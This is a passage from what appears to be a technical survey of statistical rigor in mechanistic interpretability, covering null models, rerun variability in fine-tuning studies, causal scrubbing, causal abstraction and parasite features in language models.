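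Two networks can produce the same output through different mechanisms. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. The constants added to correct the replacement's errors may contribute, since they stay the same after a disturbance while the real errors would change.

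### Which unit can carry a claim

A single feature can support a claim about the model if it recurs in SAEs trained with independent seeds, is active on the same inputs and has the same effect when removed. The seeds should change the starting weights and preferably the data order too, which most of these studies kept fixed. Without that evidence, a researcher can still make a narrower claim, for example that adding a given direction to the activations changes the output in a given way. This claim is about one vector and stays true even if no other SAE finds that vector. The researcher can't conclude from it that the direction is one of the model's own units, or that the model lacks the concept if an SAE doesn't find the direction.

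Subspaces work well for claims about where information is. For example, the claim "removing these 20 dimensions stops the model from using the name" doesn't depend on how an SAE divides those dimensions into features. But a subspace has no built-in labels, and finding one with hundreds of dimensions barely narrows down where the information is. Most of the evidence that subspaces are reproducible is also about the directions of features. Testing a claim about function would mean removing the matching subspaces found in several SAE training runs and comparing the effects on the model's output.

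Clusters of related features are closer than individual features to what people want from an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In such cases they grouped features with related meanings by hand. Barez and colleagues suggest that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent across seeds than individual features. This seems plausible, but someone grouping features by hand can make almost any two runs appear to agree. To support a claim with clusters, researchers would have to fix the grouping rule before the comparison, apply it separately to each SAE, and show that removing the corresponding clusters changes the output in the same way. Li's test comes closest, but it compared one feature with several, not one cluster with another.

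## Telling a finding from chance and from run-to-run variation

A feature that recurs in every SAE might still be one the method would find in any network. To rule this out, researchers need a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed structure is absent. They run the same analysis on the real model and the null model, and only the difference between the results is evidence for the structure. Mahale's study used random circuits of the same size as its null model.

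A null model removes one kind of structure and leaves the rest. A result that beats the null model is therefore evidence only about the structure it removes, and the same result can stand out against one null model but not another.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found points in its brain that appeared to respond to the photographs. The analysis had tested a huge number of points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Irrelevant edges can pass the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit in the same way.

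In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and three co-authors argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

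The correlations may repeat the salmon mistake, since about one direction in 20 will pass that threshold by luck. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because the researchers scored it on sentences that weren't in its training data. The probe probably worked because a random network still gives each word the same starting vector every time, so sentences with "terrible" differ consistently from sentences with "wonderful". If so, the activations do contain information about sentiment, and correcting for multiple tests wouldn't make the result disappear, but it still wouldn't show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

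Méloux and co-authors propose repeating the analysis on B networks with the same architecture and random weights. If the trained network scores T, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

They tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 randomised networks each:

- **Sentiment.** Every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did pull further ahead.
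- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations. Here the null model kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 12% of the variation in location. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations ahead of the randomised ones.

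The geography test uses random networks that keep the trained token vectors. This is a stricter null model than a fully random network, which a trained network could outperform because of its token vectors alone. Outperforming the stricter null model shows that the trained layers add something.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one of them matches the trained network, p rises to 0.095, so the sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT doesn't represent sentiment. The positive results also need care because BERT has 12 layers. A simple correction for 12 tests would require p-values below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

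Méloux and co-authors call passing this kind of test "a very low bar". A trained network can do better than every random one even when several incompatible explanations of it fit the evidence.

### What a random transformer keeps

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. A third was the model before its first training step.

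A language model described 100 features from each SAE, based on texts that activate each feature. It then tried to use each description to tell tokens that activate the feature from tokens that don't. The scores for trained and randomised models overlapped in Pythia-6.9B, but in the smallest models the trained version scored higher.

Another control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell nearly to chance. A good score evidently depends more on tokens having consistent vectors than on the network having learned anything.

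This points to a reply, which Heap and colleagues raise themselves: a random network isn't empty, because it keeps some structure from its inputs. Suppose that an input x is a sum of a few directions out of many, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A random weight matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying x by W changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE trained on Wx could find the same few active features as one trained on x, and those features would still correspond to words. This argument ignores the nonlinear steps in real layers. In small experiments, random two-layer networks made their inputs easier to describe with a few active features, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters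 more.

On this view, an SAE feature for the word "bank" in a random network correctly describes the network's activations, but the score can't show that training produced the feature. According to a comment in a forum thread about the finding, several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring pipeline.

A different measure did separate the models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share p(t) of its total activation that falls on each distinct token t, and then the entropy:

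H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, so their features mostly responded to one word or a few. But the control with new random vectors also had high entropy, so a high value alone doesn't mean a feature is abstract.

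Heap and colleagues' result concerns average description scores, which by themselves are poor evidence of learned computation. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. If an SAE's scores reflect the features it has learned, preventing it from learning them should lower the scores a lot.

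They used three baselines. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains everything else. The second fixes the encoder directions, so that training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8. Most of the SAEs had 73,728 features and used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

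The baselines' headline scores are close to those of fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

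The close results for descriptions and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction the SAE has learned, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal about the model, and its encoder is also free to learn.

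The fully frozen baselines did worse on most measures. In one comparison, they explained 58% and 60% of the variance, against 79% for the soft-frozen SAE and 85% for the fully trained one. On causal editing, a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and a frozen encoder 0.63, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7. So training the directions helps, but the fully frozen baselines' scores are still the better evidence against the metrics, because they are high for random directions.

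Detecting a concept from one feature is the exception. In one setting, a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training. The test uses the best feature for each concept, and among tens of thousands of features, some will track the concept by luck. The salmon study showed the same problem with points in the brain.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct numbers of total and active features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of which were common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining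 about 67% of the variance.

Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, at least when the features are active independently, as they were here. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Reruns as the comparison

A random network is the wrong null model for a claim about fine-tuning, because the models before and after fine-tuning are both trained. Researchers often compare a base model with one fine-tuned version and attribute the difference to the training method. But a second run of the same method with a different seed would give a somewhat different model, so they need to measure how much the models from such runs differ.

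Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that found nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2, measured this distance in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They used three methods to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards the model when its own answers are correct. The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, here 0.37% of the model's total.

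To compare models, Chen and colleagues built a co-activation graph for each. They ran 500 ordinary text prompts through the model and recorded which SAE features were active at layers 14 and 22. The weight of the edge between feature i at layer 14 and feature j at layer 22 is

w(i, j) = average over prompts of zᵢ × zⱼ

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two features' activities. (Only the 2,000 largest products for each prompt count.) The graph keeps the 10,000 edges with the largest weights. An edge in this graph means that two features tend to be active together. Unlike an edge in a circuit, it is no evidence that one affects the other.

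All the graphs use the same SAEs, trained on the base model, so their edges are comparable. The distance D between two graphs is 1 minus their Jaccard index. The distances between all pairs of runs form the rerun band, and a run lies outside the band if its distance from the base model is greater than the largest distance between two runs.

| Training | Runs in band | Distance between runs | Distance from base | Outside the band |
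|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

(The first row includes an earlier SFT run that isn't part of the band.)

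SFT replaced roughly 300 of the base model's 10,000 edges, while two SFT runs with different seeds differed from each other by roughly 180. Changing the seed therefore produces a difference more than half as large as the apparent effect of SFT, but the effect is still clearly larger. It also clearly exceeded the variation between runs when Chen and colleagues trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA. The effect of DPO was at the edge of the range of variation between its runs at every length of training, and the effect of GRPO was within its range.

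The GRPO model had learned its task, as its accuracy on 100 held-out questions rose from 53% to about 89%. Its band is also harder to exceed, because it mixes runs of 100 to 300 steps and includes one run with a different reward.

Training may have had a consistent effect even if the distance falls inside the band. Suppose every run replaces the same s edges of the base graph, plus n edges of its own. The base then differs from each run by s + n edges, and two runs differ from each other by 2n, so the base lies outside the band only if s is greater than n. By this arithmetic, SFT's shared change is about 215 edges and each run's own change is about 90. For DPO at 29 steps, both are about 80, so a consistent effect could be as large as the random one and still go undetected.

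A failure to detect a difference is informative only if the method could have detected one. On ordinary text, SFT stood out, so the method can detect a difference there. Chen and colleagues also tried function-calling prompts, which are closer to what the models were learning. With those prompts, the standard deviation of the distances between GRPO runs was about 25 times larger, and even SFT no longer stood out. They drew no conclusion from that version of the test.

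In one case, the choice of null model changes the conclusion completely. In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1% of active features at layer 22 receive 42.9% of the total edge weight. The base model's figure is 42.7%, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to do with the concentration. A study of the GRPO model alone might have credited reinforcement learning, because the concentration is far above the roughly 33% that results from shuffling the weights among the base graph's edges.

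### How much a few runs can prove

SFT's distance from the base was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between runs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard deviation comes from six distances between only four runs, and those distances aren't independent. Chen and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, the number of runs limits the strength of the evidence, however large the effect.

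Suppose that fine-tuning changes the graph no more than a rerun does, so that the base model behaves like one more run. There are then k + 1 interchangeable models. The strongest possible result is that the base is further from every run than any two runs are from each other. At most one model can be the outlier in this sense. If A and C both were, then for any third model G, A would have to be further from G than C is, and C would have to be further from G than A is, which is impossible. Each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to be the outlier, so

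p ≤ 1 / (k + 1)

and nothing smaller follows from the data alone. Four runs give 0.2, and a p-value of 0.05 takes 19 runs, all outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs. All 20 were outside, for a p-value of at most 1/21, or about 0.048. The test against random networks has the same limit, with B networks in place of k runs.

For a single fine-tuned model, the bound is weaker still, at 1/k. Published models often come with no reruns. Chen and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a public series of models with one checkpoint for each stage of training, and found only one pair of comparable runs, so even a perfect result could not go below 1/3.

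The bound depends on treating the base model as one more run, although every run starts from it. If runs drift from the base independently, the base should be closer to each run than the runs are to one another, and it would be even less likely to be an outlier by chance. Chen and colleagues don't claim that this holds for their graphs.

Comparing two training methods directly takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, the four SFT runs were 0.0571 to 0.0615 from the base and the four DPO runs were 0.0317 to 0.0356 from it, so the ranges don't overlap. There are 70 ways to split eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them put the four largest distances in one group. If the methods made no difference, the probability of a split with no overlap would be 2/70, or about 0.029.

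Chen and colleagues calculated this figure after seeing the data, so it is less convincing than a planned test. The SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times that of the DPO runs, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The result is evidence that these two recipes differ, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference is due to the training objective and how much to the other settings.

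### A trend that came from the hardware

Chen and colleagues originally reported that DPO's effect grew with training, with 0 of 4 runs outside the band at 12 steps, 2 of 4 at 29 and 4 of 4 at 60. They later discovered that they had built the base model's graph on one type of GPU and most of the DPO graphs on others.

When the researchers rebuilt the base graph on a different type of GPU, with the same weights, code and prompts, it moved by 0.0367, about the distance between two training runs. Rebuilding a graph on its original type of GPU reproduced it exactly, so the hardware caused the change, not random variation between builds. The researchers suspect that small differences in rounding change the order of edges near the 10,000-edge cut-off.

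When every graph was built on the same type of GPU, the counts became 3, 1 and 3 out of 4, and Chen and colleagues withdrew their claim about the length of training. The SFT result barely changed, falling from 19.9 standard deviations to 17.8.

The hardware effect is large enough to suggest another explanation for DPO's results. If rounding alone can replace nearly 200 edges, almost any small change to the weights might do the same. DPO's distance from the base was about 0.033 after 12 steps and 0.034 after 60, as we would expect if most of that distance came from edges swapping places near the cut-off. In that case, the estimate of 80 shared edges would be too high. Checking whether the DPO runs all lost the same edges would help test this explanation.

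### From a changed graph to a mechanism

The SFT graph reliably differs from the base graph, but the model could still be doing the same computation. The first indication of this came from the edges that SFT dropped but the base and all the GRPO models kept. A single feature at layer 22, which responds to numbers, white space and markup, received 63% of their total weight. If SFT had weakened a real connection, removing the features at the other end of those edges should affect this feature less in the SFT model than in the base. Removing them raised its activity by 5.7% in the SFT model and 4.9% in the base, so the connection was no weaker.

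Chen and colleagues then registered a larger test on 4,816 new prompts. They identified the layer-14 features that appeared only in the SFT graph, replaced their contributions with values from another prompt, and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. They did the same for features that appeared only in the base graph, and made both replacements in both models. Writing Δ(model, features) for the change in output, they calculated

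I = [Δ(SFT, SFT-only) − Δ(SFT, base-only)] − [Δ(base, SFT-only) − Δ(base, base-only)]

If fine-tuning had made the SFT-only features more important, the quantity I would be positive. The subtraction matters because some features have a large effect in any model.

The SFT-only features had a large effect. With 10,000-edge graphs, replacing them changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much on average as replacing random features that were active equally often (3.5 times by the median). But the value of I was negative, at −0.016 with 10,000-edge graphs and −0.027 with 5,000-edge graphs, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. With 2,000-edge graphs, the base-only features had less effect than random ones, so the registered rules did not allow I to be interpreted.

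The negative values are only about 5% as large as the effect of replacing the SFT-only features in the SFT model. These features seem to matter about equally in both models, and slightly less after SFT when compared with the base-only features. Chen and colleagues therefore claim that SFT changes which features are active together, and no longer describe the change as "rewiring".

Even the comparison with random features depended on how the random features were chosen. In a pilot with 5,000-edge graphs, they were matched using a single prompt, and the SFT-only features appeared to have more than 60 times the effect of the random ones in the base model. In the full test, which used better-matched random features along with other corrections, the ratio fell to about 20. It fell mainly because the measured effect of the random features more than tripled, while that of the SFT-only features hardly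 changed.

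## Turning an interpretation into a precise hypothesis

Chen and colleagues stopped describing the effect of fine-tuning as "rewiring" after they tested a precise version of the idea and it failed. Many claims about circuits are too vague to fail such a test. For example, Wang and colleagues concluded, roughly, that each Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small moves the name to the output, which could mean at least four different things.

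Let h(x) be the head's output on prompt x, and let Y(x, h) be the logit difference on x when the head's output is h.

| Reading | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The right name is easier to predict from h(x) than without it |
| Average effect of one intervention | Y(x, h(x′)) − Y(x, h(x)) is negative on average over a distribution of prompt pairs |
| All inputs | Y(x, h(x′)) − Y(x, h(x)) is negative for every pair in a defined set |
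| One prompt, under an intervention never made | On prompt x₀, the model would have chosen the wrong name if the head's output had been h* |

Some of these statements can be true of a head while others are false. The correlation would hold even if no later part of the network used the head's output. Suppose that patching the head lowers the logit difference by 2 on 90 prompts out of 100 and raises it by 1 on the other 10. The average change is −1.7, so the second statement is true and the third is false. The fourth can be false even on one of the 90 prompts, because if the difference starts at 5, it falls only to 3 and the right name still has the higher logit.

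### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was an early attempt to derive the test of a claim mechanically from the claim itself. Its hypotheses have three parts: a graph G of the model's computation, a simpler graph I that serves as the interpretation, and a mapping from the nodes of I to nodes of G. The mapping specifies which nodes correspond, but not which activations represent which values.

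Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D is true if either check succeeds. Node C has no effect on the answer. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A should carry the same information, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. Swapping A's activation between the two inputs should therefore leave the model's answers unchanged, and so should replacing C's activation with its activation on any other input.

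Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. The algorithm picks a reference input and works backwards from the output. For each activation that matters according to the hypothesis, it draws a random input on which the corresponding node of I has the same value, then does the same for the activations that feed into that one. Activations that supposedly don't matter come from an unrelated random input. Redwood Research then compared the average loss of the scrubbed model with that of the original:

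loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_shuffled is the loss when the model's outputs are randomly paired with the wrong labels. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged.

One test case was a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The main claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Two other claims were about where these heads get their information.

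| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads carry the checks | 93% |
| The same, plus the source of the first two heads' information | 88% |
| The same, plus the source of the third head's information | 84% |
| All three claims | 72% |

More detailed hypotheses allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. The least detailed hypothesis treats the whole model as a single step. It allows no swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. A score therefore means little unless we know how detailed the hypothesis was.

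The percentages can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. Shuffling the labels of a very confident model produces a much higher loss than guessing would. The parenthesis model's loss was 0.0003, which is the loss it would have if the two classes were equally common and it always gave the right one a probability of 99.97%. In that case, shuffling would raise the loss to about 4.06, while answering "50%" every time would give 0.69 and so count as recovering 83%. *Causal Scrubbing* acknowledges in its appendix that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction, and treats it as an aid for comparing hypotheses.

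It worked well for that purpose in the second test case, which concerned induction heads. These heads continue repeated patterns. If "AB" has appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, they raise the model's score for "B". A simple hypothesis about the heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of the loss. Redwood Research then added pathways that this hypothesis had left out, such as one that lets the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and the revised hypothesis recovered 86%.

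Formalising a claim also exposes choices that its author may not have noticed. To test the claim that four activations don't matter, the experimenter could replace all four with values from one random input, or use a different input for each. According to the appendix, these test subtly different hypotheses, because the activations keep their usual correlations with each other only when they come from the same input.

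A false hypothesis can still pass if its errors cancel. Suppose that a logit difference of 3 consists of +3 from a simple heuristic, −1 from a circuit that suppresses the heuristic, and +1 from an unnoticed mechanism. If the hypothesis includes only the heuristic, scrubbing replaces the other two contributions with values from random prompts, which might average out to zero. If they do, the scrubbed model's average logit difference is still 3, even though the hypothesis omits two of the three mechanisms. This is plausible because GPT-2 small has attention heads that lower the logit of the correct name.

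Breaking correlations can even improve a model. Suppose two sources of harmful interference each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Their sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. If scrubbing draws them from separate inputs, the variance falls to 2, so a hypothesis that ignores the correlation looks better than it should. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score most. The adversary would have to find the hidden mechanisms in both examples before it could expose them.

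### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing tests whether swaps leave the model's performance intact. Causal abstraction also uses swaps that should change the output, and tests whether it changes in the way the hypothesis predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with an algorithm that receives four values and decides whether two relations match:

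B₁ = (x₁ equals x₂), B₂ = (x₃ equals x₄), output = (B₁ equals B₂)

An interchange intervention sets one variable to the value it would have on another input. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B₁ is true and B₂ is false, so the output is false. If we give B₂ its value from the input (0, 1, 1, 1), where the last two values are equal, the output becomes true.

The same operation in a neural network is called activation patching. A network for this task might have two hidden units that compute max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). Both are zero exactly when x₃ equals x₄, so together they can represent B₂. Copying the two units' values from the run on the second input into the run on the first should also change the network's answer from false to true.

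The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this works for every permitted intervention i:

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. In practice, researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

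Trained networks rarely store a variable in a few dedicated units, so researchers first re-express the activations in new coordinates. Distributed alignment search learns an invertible map φ, usually a rotation, applies it to the activations from both inputs, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and converts back with φ⁻¹. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to find the algorithm above in a trained network, whereas a search over sets of individual neurons had failed.

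### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
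- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result is possible. If the activations identify the input exactly, an arbitrarily complex map can compute the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, the map can return an activation vector that the network only has to turn into the output the algorithm predicts.

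Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the indirect-object task and a simple algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B ... A gave to B") or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map, its interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect from the start of training. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

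With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this match doesn't prove linear maps are the right choice. A linear map will miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and a more flexible map might find a variable that isn't there.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. In their view, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of allowed maps, and even a contrived map provides real control over the network's behaviour. But such a map may not provide a good explanation, which should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. A child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the algorithm above should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child fails, the algorithm was the wrong description of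 what the child had learned. The class of maps should therefore be narrow enough for successful alignments to generalise, and the right class may differ between systems and tasks.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences, apparently because the map had learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable. Testing on new sentences with the same names did not expose the false alignment, but testing on new names would have.

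Restricting the maps to linear ones helps, but not enough, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, went on to show. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, g and n. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and has no effect on the verb. The second makes the verb plural when it exceeds 0.5. All the sentences have singular subjects, so n is 0. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

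u = (g + n)/√2, w = (g − n)/√2

Suppose an experimenter takes a masculine sentence, where (g, n) = (−1, 0), and replaces its u with the value from a feminine sentence, where (g, n) = (1, 0). Converting back to (g, n) gives (0, 1), so the verb becomes plural, although n was 0 in both sentences. An experimenter who saw only the outputs would conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

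Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. One direction separates the inputs, an unrelated direction controls the output, and the map connects them. They found the gender example in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map in just two dimensions. Rotations alone were less effective there, though a separate theorem shows they can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

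Unlike the gender rule, the idea that language models carry the one when they add is a serious proposal. The same kind of map produced a "carry" variable in Llama-3.1-8B that appeared to work. Replacing the variable's value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Yet removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. The two dimensions may contribute a little, and other parts of the model may compensate for their loss, but we would expect a larger drop if the model depended on them to carry.

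Another check is where ordinary inputs lie before any intervention. If a feature is real, such as the subject's number, they already lie in the region that produces the matching output. For the parasite features, ordinary inputs of both classes lay together in a region where the intervention changed nothing, and only the swap moved them out of it.

Researchers could restrict the maps further. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* allows only linear maps that can't lengthen a vector. This could exclude parasite features that depend on amplifying a small difference, but it would still allow the rotation in the example above, which doesn't change a vector's length. Restricting the map alone can't establish that the model itself connects the two directions.

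### Testing the intermediate steps

Interchange intervention accuracy and loss recovered both score the final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) also requires the intermediate steps to match. It splits the network t into consecutive components and the interpretation h into the same number of steps. For each step i, a function αᵢ translates activations into the interpretation's symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations. The interpretation must meet four conditions, called axioms, each with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a chosen distribution. Below, t[≤i] means the network's first i components, t[<i] those before component i, and t[>i] those after it.

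| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(t[≤i](x)) = h[≤i](α₀(x)) | The interpretation, run from the start, reaches the same state as the network |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(t[≤i](x)) = h[i](αᵢ₋₁(t[<i](x))) | Step i alone, started from the network's own state, gives the right next state |
| Prefix replaceability | t(x) = t[>i](γᵢ(h[≤i](α₀(x)))) | The interpretation can replace everything up to step i without changing the output |
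| Component replaceability | t(x) = t[>i](γᵢ(h[i](αᵢ₋₁(t[<i](x))))) | The interpretation can replace step i alone without changing the output |

The prefix conditions are necessary because errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong 5% of the time, the component conditions alone can't rule out that the whole chain is wrong every time.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula with up to five variables and ten clauses, such as "(x₀ or x₁)" and "(x₁ or not x₂)". The model predicts whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause, and it was right 99.76% of the time. According to their interpretation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer test it against the 32 possible assignments. The output is "satisfiable" if any of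 these neurons is active.

They described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simpler version, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. In the more complex version, a decision tree predicts each neuron's activity, so some satisfying assignments can also make a neuron less active. The table gives the upper limits of 95% confidence intervals for the error rates. For these components, the prefix and component versions of each axiom have the same error.

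| Component | Interpretation | Internal state wrong | Output changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Parses clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Second-layer neurons | Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Second-layer neurons | Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The lists predict the neurons' behavior less accurately, but replacing the neurons with them changes the output less. This is probably because "satisfiable" needs only one active neuron, so an interpretation can get many neurons wrong and still reach the right answer. A researcher who tested only the output would have chosen the less accurate description of the model's internal steps.

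The results also depend on the translations. The 0.004% for the first layer, which corresponds to no errors in 80,000 test formulas, was calculated by counting "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If the order has to match, the error is 84.9%. Ignoring order is reasonable here, since it doesn't affect the logic and hardly affects the second layer. The choice of γ for the neurons is more questionable. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but translated "active" back into the number 2. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons with the decision trees changed 24.9% of outputs instead of 1.3%. Interpreting the neurons as simply on or off therefore leaves out something about their strength that the model depends on.

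Continuous values create a similar problem, because the same informal interpretation can pass one precise test and fail another. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published interpretation of a network that does modular addition, in which the intermediate values are sines and cosines. The interpretation matched the network perfectly when they treated two intermediate states as equal if their later effects were the same. When they instead rounded the second component's values to one decimal place, its error was 100%.

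### Which question the evidence answers

All these frameworks test a hypothesis that somebody has already written down. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, concentrate on whether the evidence is of the right kind for the claim. They ask researchers to state three things: the estimand, the interventions they are allowed to make, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that those interventions can't tell apart. (If that set contains incompatible explanations, the mechanism is non-identifiable.)

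The main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Let y indicate whether the model refuses, and r be its activations at one layer.

At the associational level, the estimand is how well r predicts refusal, or whether P(y | r) differs from P(y). A researcher can estimate it by training a probe on recorded activations, without intervening on the model. If the probe predicts refusal well, refusal can be decoded from the layer, but the layer may not compute it, because an earlier layer might influence both r and the decision by separate routes.

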